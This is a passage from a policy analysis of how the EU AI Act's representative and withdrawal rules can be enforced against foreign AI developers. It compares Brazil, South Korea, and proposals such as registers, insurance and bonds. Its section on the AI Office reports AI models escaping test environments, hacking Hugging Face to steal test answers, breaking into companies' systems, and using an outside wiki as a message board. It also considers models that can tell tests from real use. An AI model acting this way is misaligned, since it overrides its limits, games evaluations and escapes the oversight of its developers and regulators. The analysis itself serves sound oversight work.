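Americans did better by suing Clearview at home. In March 2025, a federal court in Illinois approved a settlement that gives people whose faces are in Clearview's database a 23% stake in the company. Clearview did not have the cash to pay them, but the court could approve a settlement in equity because it had jurisdiction over the company.

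### Brazil blocks X

Brazil used a sanction that does not depend on the company's cooperation. The case concerned the social network X, not an AI model, but the order to name a legal representative was the same as Greece's.

In 2024 X, which then had a local representative in Brazil, refused orders from Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge, to suspend accounts that he was investigating for spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. Moraes threatened to fine and arrest the representative. On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, saying that it was protecting its staff.

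On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. It did not, and on 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X nationwide until the company appointed one, paid its fines and obeyed his earlier orders. Anyone who used a VPN to get round the block risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day, then about $9,000. The court had also frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company that Musk controls. The court took about 18 million reais in unpaid fines from the two companies, more than half of it from Starlink.

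X named a representative on 20 September, three weeks after the block began. It also suspended the accounts and paid fines totalling 28.6 million reais, about $5 million. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days.

Brazil achieved a much stronger result than Greece, because X obeyed the orders it had been resisting as well as appointing a representative. X also had far more to lose in Brazil than DeepSeek had in Greece. It had more than 20 million Brazilian users, who were starting to move to rival networks, and a social network becomes less useful to those who stay as others leave. Musk's other company had money in Brazilian banks. A chatbot's users lose less when other people stop using it, so a block might hurt an AI developer more slowly.

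Millions of Brazilians who had done nothing wrong lost a service they used for news and work, and ordinary users could be fined for getting round the block. Critics also objected to one judge having so much power over public debate, although a panel of five Supreme Court judges, including Moraes, upheld the block unanimously. A European authority that wanted to block a chatbot would have to show that cutting off every user was a proportionate response to a missing representative, which would be difficult for most chatbots.

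Brazil's experience also points to a problem with making representatives personally answerable. When the judge threatened to arrest the company's representative, the company moved that person out of his reach. A compliance firm in Tallinn whose directors risked prison for a client's conduct would either vet that client very carefully or decline to represent it, so the most defiant developers might find nobody willing to take the job.

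### South Korea's duty for AI companies

South Korea now requires domestic representatives for AI as well as for data protection. Its AI Basic Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 22 January 2026. A foreign AI company with no address or place of business in the country must name a representative in writing and report the appointment to the science ministry if it passes any of three thresholds: total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about €600 million), annual revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about €6 million), or an average of a million daily users in South Korea.

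The representative submits the results of the safety measures that the Act requires for the most powerful models. It can ask the ministry to confirm whether a system is "high-impact", the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk category, and it supports the developer's safety measures for such systems. Unlike an Article 54 representative, it does not have to resign and report a developer that breaks the law.

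The Act addresses a weakness of the European rules more directly by treating the developer as having broken the law if its representative does so in carrying out these tasks. A developer therefore can't escape liability by hiring a careless firm and blaming it. This helps only if the developer's own penalty is large enough to be worth avoiding. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won (less than €20,000), which a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won takes in about every 16 minutes.

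The thresholds spare small companies the expense of a representative, but they are based on past sales and usage. A newcomer that becomes popular within days, as DeepSeek did, could operate in Korea for months before it had to appoint one.

When the Act took effect, Korean press reports identified OpenAI and Google as the foreign companies that met the thresholds. That means they must appoint a representative, but it doesn't show that they have. Neither company is a hard test of the requirement, because both already have staff and customers in Seoul. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so a foreign developer that ignores the duty won't risk a fine before January 2027.

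## What can be stopped when the product is an AI model

Customs officers who doubt a shipment of dolls is safe can hold it until a laboratory has tested the plastic, but a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) never passes through a port. Europeans may use a model running on a server in Oregon or a copy in a Frankfurt data centre, download it for free, or use it as part of a German company's app. An EU order can stop much more on some of these routes than on others, and on most of them it works only if the developer obeys.

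### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets them out by article of the AI Act:

- Article 91 lets it request documents and other information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or have outside experts do so, and demand the access they need. That can include the source code.
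- Article 93 lets it tell the developer to meet a neglected duty, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses.

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks with developers about compliance, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice". If a company ignores a formal request for information, the Commission can send another, and can fine the company if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Before it uses Article 93, the AI Office usually holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

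All these measures are aimed at the developer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the strongest of them as a power to "request that a provider restrict, withdraw, or recall a model". Inspectors can seize dolls from a warehouse, but the AI Office has to rely on asking the developer to remove the model and fining it if it refuses.

It is also unclear what recalling a model would involve. The AI Act defines a recall only for AI systems, as returning them to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling them. Developers can also say they have shut a model down and are using a different one, according to Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). A laboratory that releases several models a year could replace the offending version before the dialogue about it had finished.

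### Four routes into the Union

| Route | Who is within reach | What binds them | What an order could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service run from servers abroad | The developer's representative or subsidiary, if it has one | The developer's duties for its model; the representative's own duties | All ordinary European use, if the developer obeys |
| Model hosted by a cloud company in the EU | The cloud company and its data centre | No duty as importer or distributor of the model | The hosting, if the developer controls it and obeys |
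| Open weights | European users, and any representative | The developer's duties; users' duties for whatever they build | New downloads from the developer, but not existing copies |
| Model inside an EU company's product | The EU company | Its duties as provider of the product | That product, but not others built on the same model |

### Servers abroad

If the Commission tells the San Francisco laboratory to withdraw the model behind its chatbot, the laboratory can block European accounts and internet addresses within hours. Customers have no copies at home, because the model never left the laboratory's servers. Some people will get around the block by using a VPN to hide their location, but an order the developer obeys would still work better than any toy recall.

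If the laboratory ignores the order, the service stays online. A Brazilian judge ordered internet providers to block X, but Article 93 does not give the Commission that power. National authorities may be able to have a chatbot's website blocked. The Market Surveillance Regulation, which the AI Act applies to AI systems, lets them require internet companies to restrict access to a website if nothing else will remove a serious risk. Businesses that connect their own software to the model could still use it.

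Regulators can also reach a developer through another company. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after sexually explicit manipulated images appeared on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* notes that the investigation rests on the Digital Services Act, so the Commission didn't have to wait for its AI Act powers. This approach is practical against xAI because X distributes its chatbot and has a large European business. It would be harder to use against DeepSeek, whose app stayed in German app stores even after Berlin's commissioner reported it to Apple and Google.

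### A copy in a European data centre

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out other developers' models from data centres in Europe. A copy of a model on a disk in Frankfurt is the closest equivalent to a container of dolls at a port, because German officials could physically reach it. But the AI Act has no importer or distributor role for models, so a company that only hosts a model has no duty to check whether the developer has complied or appointed a representative.

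The AI Office would have to send a withdrawal order to the developer, which could then tell the cloud company to remove the model. That should work for an American laboratory that licenses its model to the cloud company, because the laboratory can end the licence. It wouldn't work for open weights released by a Hangzhou developer if the licence lets anyone host them, because the cloud company doesn't need the developer's continuing permission.

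A large cloud company would probably stop offering a model that the Commission had publicly called dangerous, because it has a reputation and European customers to protect. But the AI Act's rules on models would not require it to stop.

### Weights that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest to stop because the developer cannot switch off copies that run on other people's computers. Suppose people have downloaded the Hangzhou laboratory's model 100,000 times before the Commission demands a recall. The laboratory can take down its own download page, but even if 99% of the copies disappear, 1,000 remain, and anyone who has one can put it online again.

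Christakis and Raj report that downloads of DeepSeek rose by 960% worldwide in the nine months after the release of its R1 model. Italy's ban was in force for almost all of that time. The percentage is so high partly because few people had heard of the company before. The worldwide figure doesn't show how many downloads were in the EU, but it does suggest that DeepSeek could grow without Europe. Christakis and Raj also cite Microsoft research that puts DeepSeek's market share at 49% in Cuba and between 11% and 18% in parts of Africa, while its share in Western countries stayed low.

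Christakis and Raj credit regulators with keeping that Western share down, although Western users also had more well-known American chatbots to choose from. They add that shutting out DeepSeek may simply make Europe more dependent on American companies.

The best time to stop an open-weight model is before its release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models at that stage. However, a test would be useful only if the AI Office knew about the model, got access to it and finished testing before the developer released it. A representative could help arrange this, since the developer must appoint one before it places a systemic-risk model on the market. But the Act sets no minimum period between the appointment and the release, so the developer could appoint a representative and publish the weights on the same day.

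### A model inside a European product

A Berlin company that sells a legal-advice tool built on an American model is easy to find and has assets in Germany. National authorities supervise tools like this. If the tool breaks the rules for AI systems, the German authority can order the company to correct it or stop selling it.

An order against a tool built on an American model doesn't stop the model itself. If 500 European companies have built products on the model, authorities might need 500 orders to remove them all, each with its own legal grounds. One withdrawal order against the developer would be much quicker, but it would also affect hundreds of companies that had done nothing wrong.

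EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be their single contact point for supervising AI. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

Cornelißen advises European software teams to build products that can switch models by changing a setting, and to test a second supplier in advance. A company that had done this could survive a withdrawal order with little disruption. If enough companies did so, the Commission would also find it easier to issue such an order.

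### What the AI Office has done so far

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos, which had caused alarm about cyberattacks. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began.

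By 10 September ENISA was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new powers may have led Anthropic to give access, but they can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had offered access when nobody could compel it to.

The main test of the powers came from accidents. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to steal the answers to their own test, as The Next Web reports. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests. According to a report carried by Euronext, Commission officials said both developers had told them before the news became public. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.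 Both accounts could be true if the Commission didn't pass the news on to Parliament.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies and the security questions only to some developers of the most advanced models. The security questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the recipients.

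Contacting developers abroad was fairly easy, but learning about accidents was harder, even though Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI filed a report after its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known of the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. Soares says OpenAI did not file a required report about another incident, in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching it.

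In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests because it considered the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports this, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission asked for more information in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

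*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, the AI Office had therefore publicly done no more than question the two companies. This is slow, given that the questions concerned attacks on outside organisations, but an order based on poor evidence would be easier for the companies to challenge in court.

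### Representatives and signatories

Prighter, the Vienna firm that DeepSeek hired as its data protection representative, also represents developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Its founder, Mätzler, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August requests show the AI Office expects developers to have appointed a representative by now. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the law does require it. DeepSeek's data protection mandate would not satisfy Article 54, which requires a separate mandate, so it does not show whether DeepSeek complies with the AI Act.

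Subsidiaries are a better guide to which developers have something to lose. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have companies in Ireland. Among Chinese developers, Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has a large European business through its marketplace AliExpress, while DeepSeek has no comparable business there. A regulator may not be able to make that business pay for a breach by another company in the group, but Alibaba still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the EU.

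Developers can also sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act; developers that don't sign have to show it by other means. Soares notes that signatories promise to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents. The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among them. When the Code came out in 2025, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

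Signing the Code does not guarantee much by itself, since OpenAI had signed it when it failed to report the RubyGems incident. But the Code gives the AI Office specific promises to check, and a promise to report such incidents is much easier to enforce than a general duty to reduce risk.

### What a representative could check

A representative for a general-purpose model must verify that the developer has met its obligations, including those on systemic risk. Part of this requires only ordinary office skills. The representative can confirm that the safety report exists, covers the required subjects and describes the model on sale. It can also ask the developer for a list of security incidents and compare it with the reports sent to the AI Office. If the developer had answered honestly, that comparison would have exposed the missing RubyGems report months before outside researchers revealed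 the attack in September.

It is much harder to check whether the safety report is right. Suppose the report concludes that the model is unlikely to escape human control because it did not try to in 500 tests. The representative would have to judge whether those tests were hard enough and whether the model could tell a test from real use. They might not be able to judge either from the file, even if it meets every formal requirement.

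The representative would also have to find what the developer had left out of the report. If the model had escaped in three other tests that the report did not mention, the report would look the same. Only someone who could search the developer's internal records would have a chance of finding the missing results.

A small compliance firm could hardly afford such a search. A yearly fee of €20,000 pays for 20 days of a specialist's time at €1,000 a day, with nothing left for the firm's other work or profit.

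Even a representative that found the developer's evidence weak might not know what to do about it. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but not to prove that a model is safe. Doubts about the evidence would not by themselves show that the developer had broken the law, so they would not clearly oblige the representative to resign. A representative could honestly confirm that the developer had complied while experts still disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

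The AI Office faces a similar problem. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. But the AI Office can demand access to the model and run its own tests, which the Act does not entitle a representative to do.

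### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The duty to appoint a representative applies only to models placed on the EU market, so a laboratory in San Francisco that keeps its most capable model for its own researchers need not appoint one for it. The laboratory may have a representative for the weaker model behind its chatbot, but Article 54 does not require that representative to ask about the laboratory's other work.

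Article 2 of the Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A model's accidental break-in at a real company fits that definition poorly.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. Developers must also tell the Commission once they know that a model they are working on will be among the most advanced, so the Act applies to some extent before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the summer's incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

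Lawyers dispute this. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as placing a product on the market, and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The Commission's argument is stronger if the developer later sells the model, because a risk assessment that ignored an escape during testing would be plainly incomplete. It is weaker if the developer never intends to sell the model, because the Act defines a provider partly by what it puts on the market.

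Even if the Commission wins that argument, withdrawal is the wrong remedy for a model that nobody in Europe can buy. OpenAI's agents reached the wiki in Graz over the internet, and an order to stop selling a model to Europeans would not have prevented that. To prevent another such incident, the AI Office would have to make the laboratory change how it tests its models. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

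### What a withdrawal would cost an American developer

Most leading American developers have offices, customers and income in the EU, which is a reason for optimism. Suppose a laboratory has worldwide sales of €20 billion a year, a fifth of them in the EU. The Commission could fine it at most €600 million, or about 55 days of its EU sales. Withdrawing all its models from the EU for longer than that would cost it more than the maximum fine, and it might permanently lose customers who had switched to a competitor.

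A developer in that position has good reason to cooperate before the Commission orders anything, and events since August partly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the Commission's questions, and ENISA has been able to test both companies' models, all without a fine or a withdrawal order. But the companies' first answers did not satisfy the AI Office, and answering questions is a much smaller concession than delaying a model or changing how they train it.

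The Commission may also hesitate to use its strongest power, because European businesses and their customers would lose the model too. Enforcement could also worsen already tense relations between the Commission and the large American companies, according to Help Net Security. Regnier said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Developers may reasonably conclude that less serious cases will lead to more questions rather than a recall.

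The Commission has much less bargaining power over a laboratory that gives its weights away and earns little in Europe.

The developer's own government is in a stronger position than a foreign one. The US government can act directly against an American laboratory's staff, offices and bank accounts, while the EU has to rely on whatever the laboratory has chosen to put in Europe. Cornelißen cites American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example of how quickly European products can lose access to a model.

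## Proposals to strengthen or replace the representative

An AI developer with no assets in Europe can satisfy Article 54 by hiring a small firm that sees little of the developer's work and could not pay for the damage from an accident. Reformers want either to strengthen these firms or to give the role to a business with more assets at stake. Most of their proposals concern toys, chargers and other goods shipped in parcels, and only some would work for AI.

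### Certified representatives

The retailers' association EuroCommerce (2026) wants every product without a European manufacturer or importer to have a certified representative that is "fully responsible for product compliance". Online marketplaces would have to look the representative up in a central EU database. EuroCommerce argues that the representative named on a product is often fictitious, that a real one may have no mandate from the seller or not know about the product, and that even a genuine one has only limited tasks.

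Under this scheme, the Dublin firm that represents the Shenzhen doll brand would itself be responsible for the banned softener and could no longer reply that the factory chose the plastic. It would therefore want laboratory tests before signing and would charge for them. Its job would be close to an importer's, except that it would not hold any stock.

EuroCommerce sets no entry conditions for certification, such as minimum capital, staff, insurance or a financial guarantee. It suggests only that an EU market surveillance authority, if the EU creates one, could oversee the firms and the certification process. Without financial conditions, a firm with €5,000 in the bank could be certified and would then be fully responsible for a recall it could not fund. The Dutch inspections showed that formal qualifications would not be enough either. A certifier would learn more by testing whether each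 applicant can find a hidden fault in a real file.

EuroCommerce also admits that it has not worked out how to verify an active mandate for every product on a marketplace. Certification would show that the Dublin firm is genuine, but not that it has agreed to represent the seller using its name. The EU's medical device database partly solves this problem. When a foreign manufacturer registers, its representative must confirm the details before the application goes to the authority, so the manufacturer can't register using a representative's name without consent. Marketplace sellers change their products much more often, so they would need a faster check, such as a code that the representative issues for each product.

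For general-purpose models, checking mandates would be easy, because the AI Office deals with dozens of developers rather than millions of listings. Making representatives fully responsible would be harder, because no small compliance firm could sensibly take the job if it shared a developer's exposure to a €600 million fine. A certificate that covered only competence and access would be more realistic. The firm would need a contractual right to search the developer's incident records and staff who can judge safety tests, while the developer would stay responsible for the model.

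### Marketplaces as the last resort

BEUC and the coalition of 88 associations propose making online marketplaces responsible for a product when nobody else in the EU is. This addresses the most common failure in the 2023 checks, in which most sellers named no operator. The coalition's letter, which BEUC published, also covers social media and live-streaming services that sell goods for others. A platform would also count as placing a product on the market if it met the average-consumer test in the Product Liability Directive.

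BEUC wants stronger enforcement of the new duty. Under its proposal, the EU itself could carry out inspections, request corrective action and impose penalties in cross-border cases, and the Commission could audit how well national authorities do their work.

Marketplaces seem to respond to simple duties placed directly on them. The Brussels Times reports that 91% of the marketplaces checked in 2026 had registered with the EU's Safety Gate portal and named a contact for authorities, up from 53% a year earlier. All of them had a contact point for consumers, up from 64%. Their sellers' listings were much less complete.

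Making a marketplace check products properly is harder. The EU backed Temu's improvement plan in October, after the €200 million fine, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). A month later, the Commission issued provisional findings against the company. The fine evidently got Temu to negotiate, but nobody has yet shown that the dolls it sells are safer.

Britain is considering a similar change. On 31 March 2026, its government opened two consultations on proposals to make marketplaces responsible for safety checks wherever they or their sellers are based, according to Mondaq's *From passive host to proactive gatekeeper*. Because these are still proposals, there are no results to compare with the EU's.

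### An operator's name in every customs declaration

If customs declarations named the responsible operator, a computer could check every parcel. It could hold all 100,000 dolls from the seller in the earlier example, whereas officers opening parcels by hand would find about eight. The seller would probably respond by entering a false name, so the computer would also need a list of genuine mandates to check names against.

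The Commission proposed this as part of its customs reform in 2023. Parliament adopted its position in March 2024 and the member states adopted theirs in June 2025, which allowed negotiations on a final text to begin. Under the Commission's original timetable, e-commerce parcels would have moved to a new EU data hub in 2028, but not all importers would have had to use the hub until 2038. The Commission later called for parts of the reform to start sooner, along with a possible handling fee on goods sent directly to consumers.

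In December 2025, EU finance ministers agreed on a flat customs duty of €3 per item in low-value parcels from 1 July 2026. A seller shipping 100,000 dolls separately would owe €300,000, far more than a representative would charge. But the seller owes the duty with or without a representative, so the duty creates no new reason to appoint one.

The 88 associations welcome the customs reform but point out that customs law stops applying once officers release the goods. Release does not prove that a doll is safe, and the reform gives inspectors nobody to contact if a fault appears later.

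None of this carries over directly to AI, because a model has no customs declaration. The closest equivalent would be a check by an app store or cloud company before it offers the model.

### The delayed European Product Act

The European Product Act is the law most likely to change Article 4. It would combine the Market Surveillance Regulation with the EU's general rules on how businesses show that products comply (Council of the EU, 2026). This would reverse a separation the EU made in 2019, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

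The Commission planned to publish the proposal in the third quarter of 2026. BEUC (2026) expected it in September, and Kroet then reported a release date of 6 October, a week late. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission's proposals on standards were out by 7 October. It is still unconfirmed whether the Product Act itself has been published, so the September draft is the best guide to its contents.

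Besides imposing duties on marketplaces, that draft would charge a fee on imports and give customs new digital tools. Euronews reports that it would also centralise some enforcement. It is unclear from these reports what would happen to Article 4 or to representatives. If marketplaces join the list of responsible operators, parents and inspectors will have a large company to pursue when the Dublin firm disappears. But sellers can go on naming letterbox companies if marketplaces only have to check that a listing names somebody.

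The fee could pay for more inspections, though perhaps not enough to change sellers' behaviour. A fee of 10 cents on each of the 5.9 billion low-value parcels in 2025 would have raised €590 million. If opening a parcel and testing its contents costs €500 on average, that would pay for 1.18 million tests, or one for every 5,000 parcels. Automatic checks of names and mandates would cover far more parcels.

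Even a published proposal would need the agreement of Parliament and the Council, which could take years. It would not change Article 54 of the AI Act unless it expressly amended that article. It would be more likely to affect AI systems, because national authorities supervise them under the Market Surveillance Regulation.

### A subsidiary in place of a hired firm

Four changes could strengthen representation for AI developers: a required subsidiary, compulsory insurance or a bond, a public register, and duties on cloud hosts and app stores. Named advocates in the AI debate support insurance and cloud duties. The other ideas can be adapted from existing rules for other products and services.

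Requiring developers to set up a local subsidiary would address the problem of representatives that have no assets and no access to the developer's records. South Korea already requires foreign companies with a Korean unit to appoint that unit as their data protection representative. Turkey goes further. Since 2022, it has required foreign social networks with more than 10 million daily users there to set up their own local company as their representative. A network that doesn't appoint a representative can lose its Turkish advertising and then up to 90% of its bandwidth.

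If the EU required developers to set up a local subsidiary, it would have to require more than registration. An Irish private company can have share capital of €1, so a developer could replace a hired letterbox representative with a letterbox subsidiary. A useful rule would also set minimum capital, require staff who understand the model, and give them access to its test results.

Requiring developers to keep money within a European regulator's reach would cost OpenAI, Anthropic and Google little, because they already have Irish companies. It would matter most for a developer like DeepSeek, which would have to decide whether Europe is worth the financial exposure. If it decided against complying, it could still publish its model weights from Hangzhou.

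### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance would address Shavell's judgment-proof problem by making sure there is some money to pay victims. The European Parliament proposed it for operators of high-risk AI in October 2020, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil also supports compulsory insurance in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

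Parliament's cap would do little after a large accident. If one system injured 1,000 people, they would share the €2 million and receive €2,000 each, or 1% of the €200,000 that each had lost in the earlier example. Higher cover helps victims more but can be too expensive for a small developer. Suppose the chance of a full claim is 0.5% a year and the insurer charges one and a half times its expected loss:

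| Cover | Yearly premium | Share of a €2 million turnover | Share of a €20 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €15,000 | 0.75% | 0.000075% |
| €200 million | €1.5 million | 75% | 0.0075% |

The Toronto hiring start-up could afford the first policy but not the second, while either would be a minor expense for the San Francisco laboratory. The required cover would therefore have to rise with the harm a system could do.

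An insurer also has a better reason than a hired representative to examine the developer's safety work, because it loses money if the work is bad. But it may prefer not to sell the policy. In late 2025, several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and no insurer would cover a catastrophe that could bankrupt it. Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that came close to something worse, so that developers pay in advance for risks nobody can insure.

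EU motor insurance law offers a working precedent. It requires each motor insurer to appoint a claims representative in every other member state, with authority to settle claims. A victim who gets no reasoned reply within three months can turn to a national compensation body, which pays and then recovers the money from the insurer's side. The representative is useful because an insurance policy and a compensation fund back the claims it handles. An AI scheme could copy this, although its insurers would lack the century of accident data that motor insurers can use to calculate premiums.

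A bond would serve the regulator better. It is a bank's or insurer's guarantee to pay up to a fixed sum if the developer does not. The United States requires one from foreign importers of record, who must also have a resident agent to receive legal papers. A bond could cover the Commission's fines, which many countries do not let companies insure against. For a developer whose maximum fine is €15 million, a guarantee for the full amount would cost €150,000 a year at a rate of 1%.

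It is hard to decide when to release a bond that covers an open-weight model. Copies can cause harm years after the developer has stopped supporting the model, so a two-year bond might expire before the harm occurs, and a permanent one would be hard to buy. A developer that earns nothing in Europe would probably not post a bond.

### A public register

A public register would make it harder for developers to name a representative that does not exist or has not agreed to the role. For each model, it could list the provider, its representative and the mandate's start and end dates, and the representative would have to confirm the entry. A Berlin company could check the register before building on an American model. Anyone could see whether one small firm represented 50 developers, or whether a developer had changed representatives three times in a year.

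The EU's database of high-risk AI systems already includes a field for the representative's contact details, and the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Adding each representative's name to that list would take little work.

A register is the cheapest of the four changes and has the fewest drawbacks, but it would only help people reach a developer, not make the developer obey an order or compensate a victim. It would be most useful if other businesses had to consult it.

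### Cloud hosts and app stores

The AI Act could give cloud companies and app stores a duty like the one proposed for marketplaces. The operator of a Frankfurt data centre, for example, would check the register for a current mandate before offering a foreign model in Europe. Egan and Heim's identity checks would come earlier, when a developer rents computers to train a model. The hosts' check would apply when Europeans use the model, so it would close the gap left because the Act has no importer role for models.

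App stores have shown that they can enforce this kind of rule. The Digital Services Act requires them to collect contact details from traders, and in February 2025 Apple removed apps from its European stores if their developers had not declared whether they were traders. The analytics firm Appfigures counted more than 135,000 removals. Apple left DeepSeek in the store when Berlin's data protection commissioner alleged unlawful data transfers, but that allegation is much harder to judge than whether a developer has submitted a form.

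Hosts of open weights would find even the simple check difficult, because they first have to know whether a model needs a representative. Developers commonly estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens used about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the AI Act's threshold. With half as much data, it would fall below the threshold. A host can count the parameters from the file, but it has to rely on the developer for the number of tokens.

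The host could ask for a signed statement and refuse models that come without one. That would stop a European company from casually hosting a systemic-risk model whose developer had ignored the law, but people could still download the weights from a site in another country.

### The cost to small developers, and the risk that others leave

Small companies have a fair complaint when a rule makes them appoint many representatives. EU packaging law requires producers to appoint one in each member state where they sell. In October 2026, Parliament voted to exempt small and micro-businesses until 2035 (Packaging Europe, *EU Parliament votes to exempt small businesses from representative rules until 2035*, 2026), but this is its negotiating position and not yet law. The case for an exemption is weaker under the AI Act, which requires only one representative for the whole Union.

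Staff numbers would also be a bad way to choose which AI developers to exempt, since DeepSeek was a small company when it released R1. A threshold based on the model's capability or the number of European users would spare the Toronto start-up the heavier duties without exempting a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

Developers can also leave the European market. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use its multimodal models (which handle images as well as text). A representative's fee is unlikely to cause a withdrawal, but a €200 million insurance policy or a large bond might, especially if the developer has few European customers. If the model's weights remained easy to download, Europe would lose useful products and gain little safety. If the developer sold access from its own servers instead, leaving would at least keep most Europeans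 from using an uninsured service, which may be what the legislator wants.

### Retaliation and imitation

The American government has treated European digital rules as a trade issue. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several, including the AI developer Mistral. Requiring developers to set up an EU subsidiary or post a bond could provoke the same response. The EU could reply that the rule also covers Chinese developers and that the largest American developers already have European subsidiaries, but this may not persuade the American government.

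The more serious risk may be that if Europe demands a local company with staff and money, governments that want to censor could do the same. Russia passed a law in 2021 requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices. That September, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, reportedly after officials threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. European courts offer much better protection, but a developer that accepts the requirement in Europe will find it harder to resist elsewhere. Limiting the requirement to property, and exempting local staff from personal penalties for breaches they had no part in, would reduce the risk.

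### Private companies as judges

Certification and marketplace liability both give private firms power over who may sell. A marketplace that risks a fine for every unsafe product, and earns only a few euros from each sale, has good reason to remove any product whose safety it doubts. Likewise, if no other certified firm would take its place, a certified representative could end a developer's access to Europe by resigning, even if the developer had done nothing wrong.

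This objection is strong when the private firm has to judge safety, but weak when it only checks a fact. An app store that finds no entry in the register does not have to decide whether a model might escape human control. The AI Office can keep that decision, and the developer can challenge it in court. A representative that resigns could report its reasons to the AI Office, while the register would show only the date of resignation. The developer could then have a fixed period, such as 30 days, to find a replacement before any host had to act.

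### What trade agreements allow

Trade law may explain why so many countries accept a hired representative. Article 12.5 of the U.S.-South Korea free trade agreement bars each country from requiring the other's service suppliers to set up a representative office or any form of enterprise, or to be resident, as a condition of supplying a service across the border. Requiring an American AI company to open a Korean subsidiary would conflict with that text, but requiring it to name a Korean law firm as its representative probably would not, because the law firm is not the company's own office.

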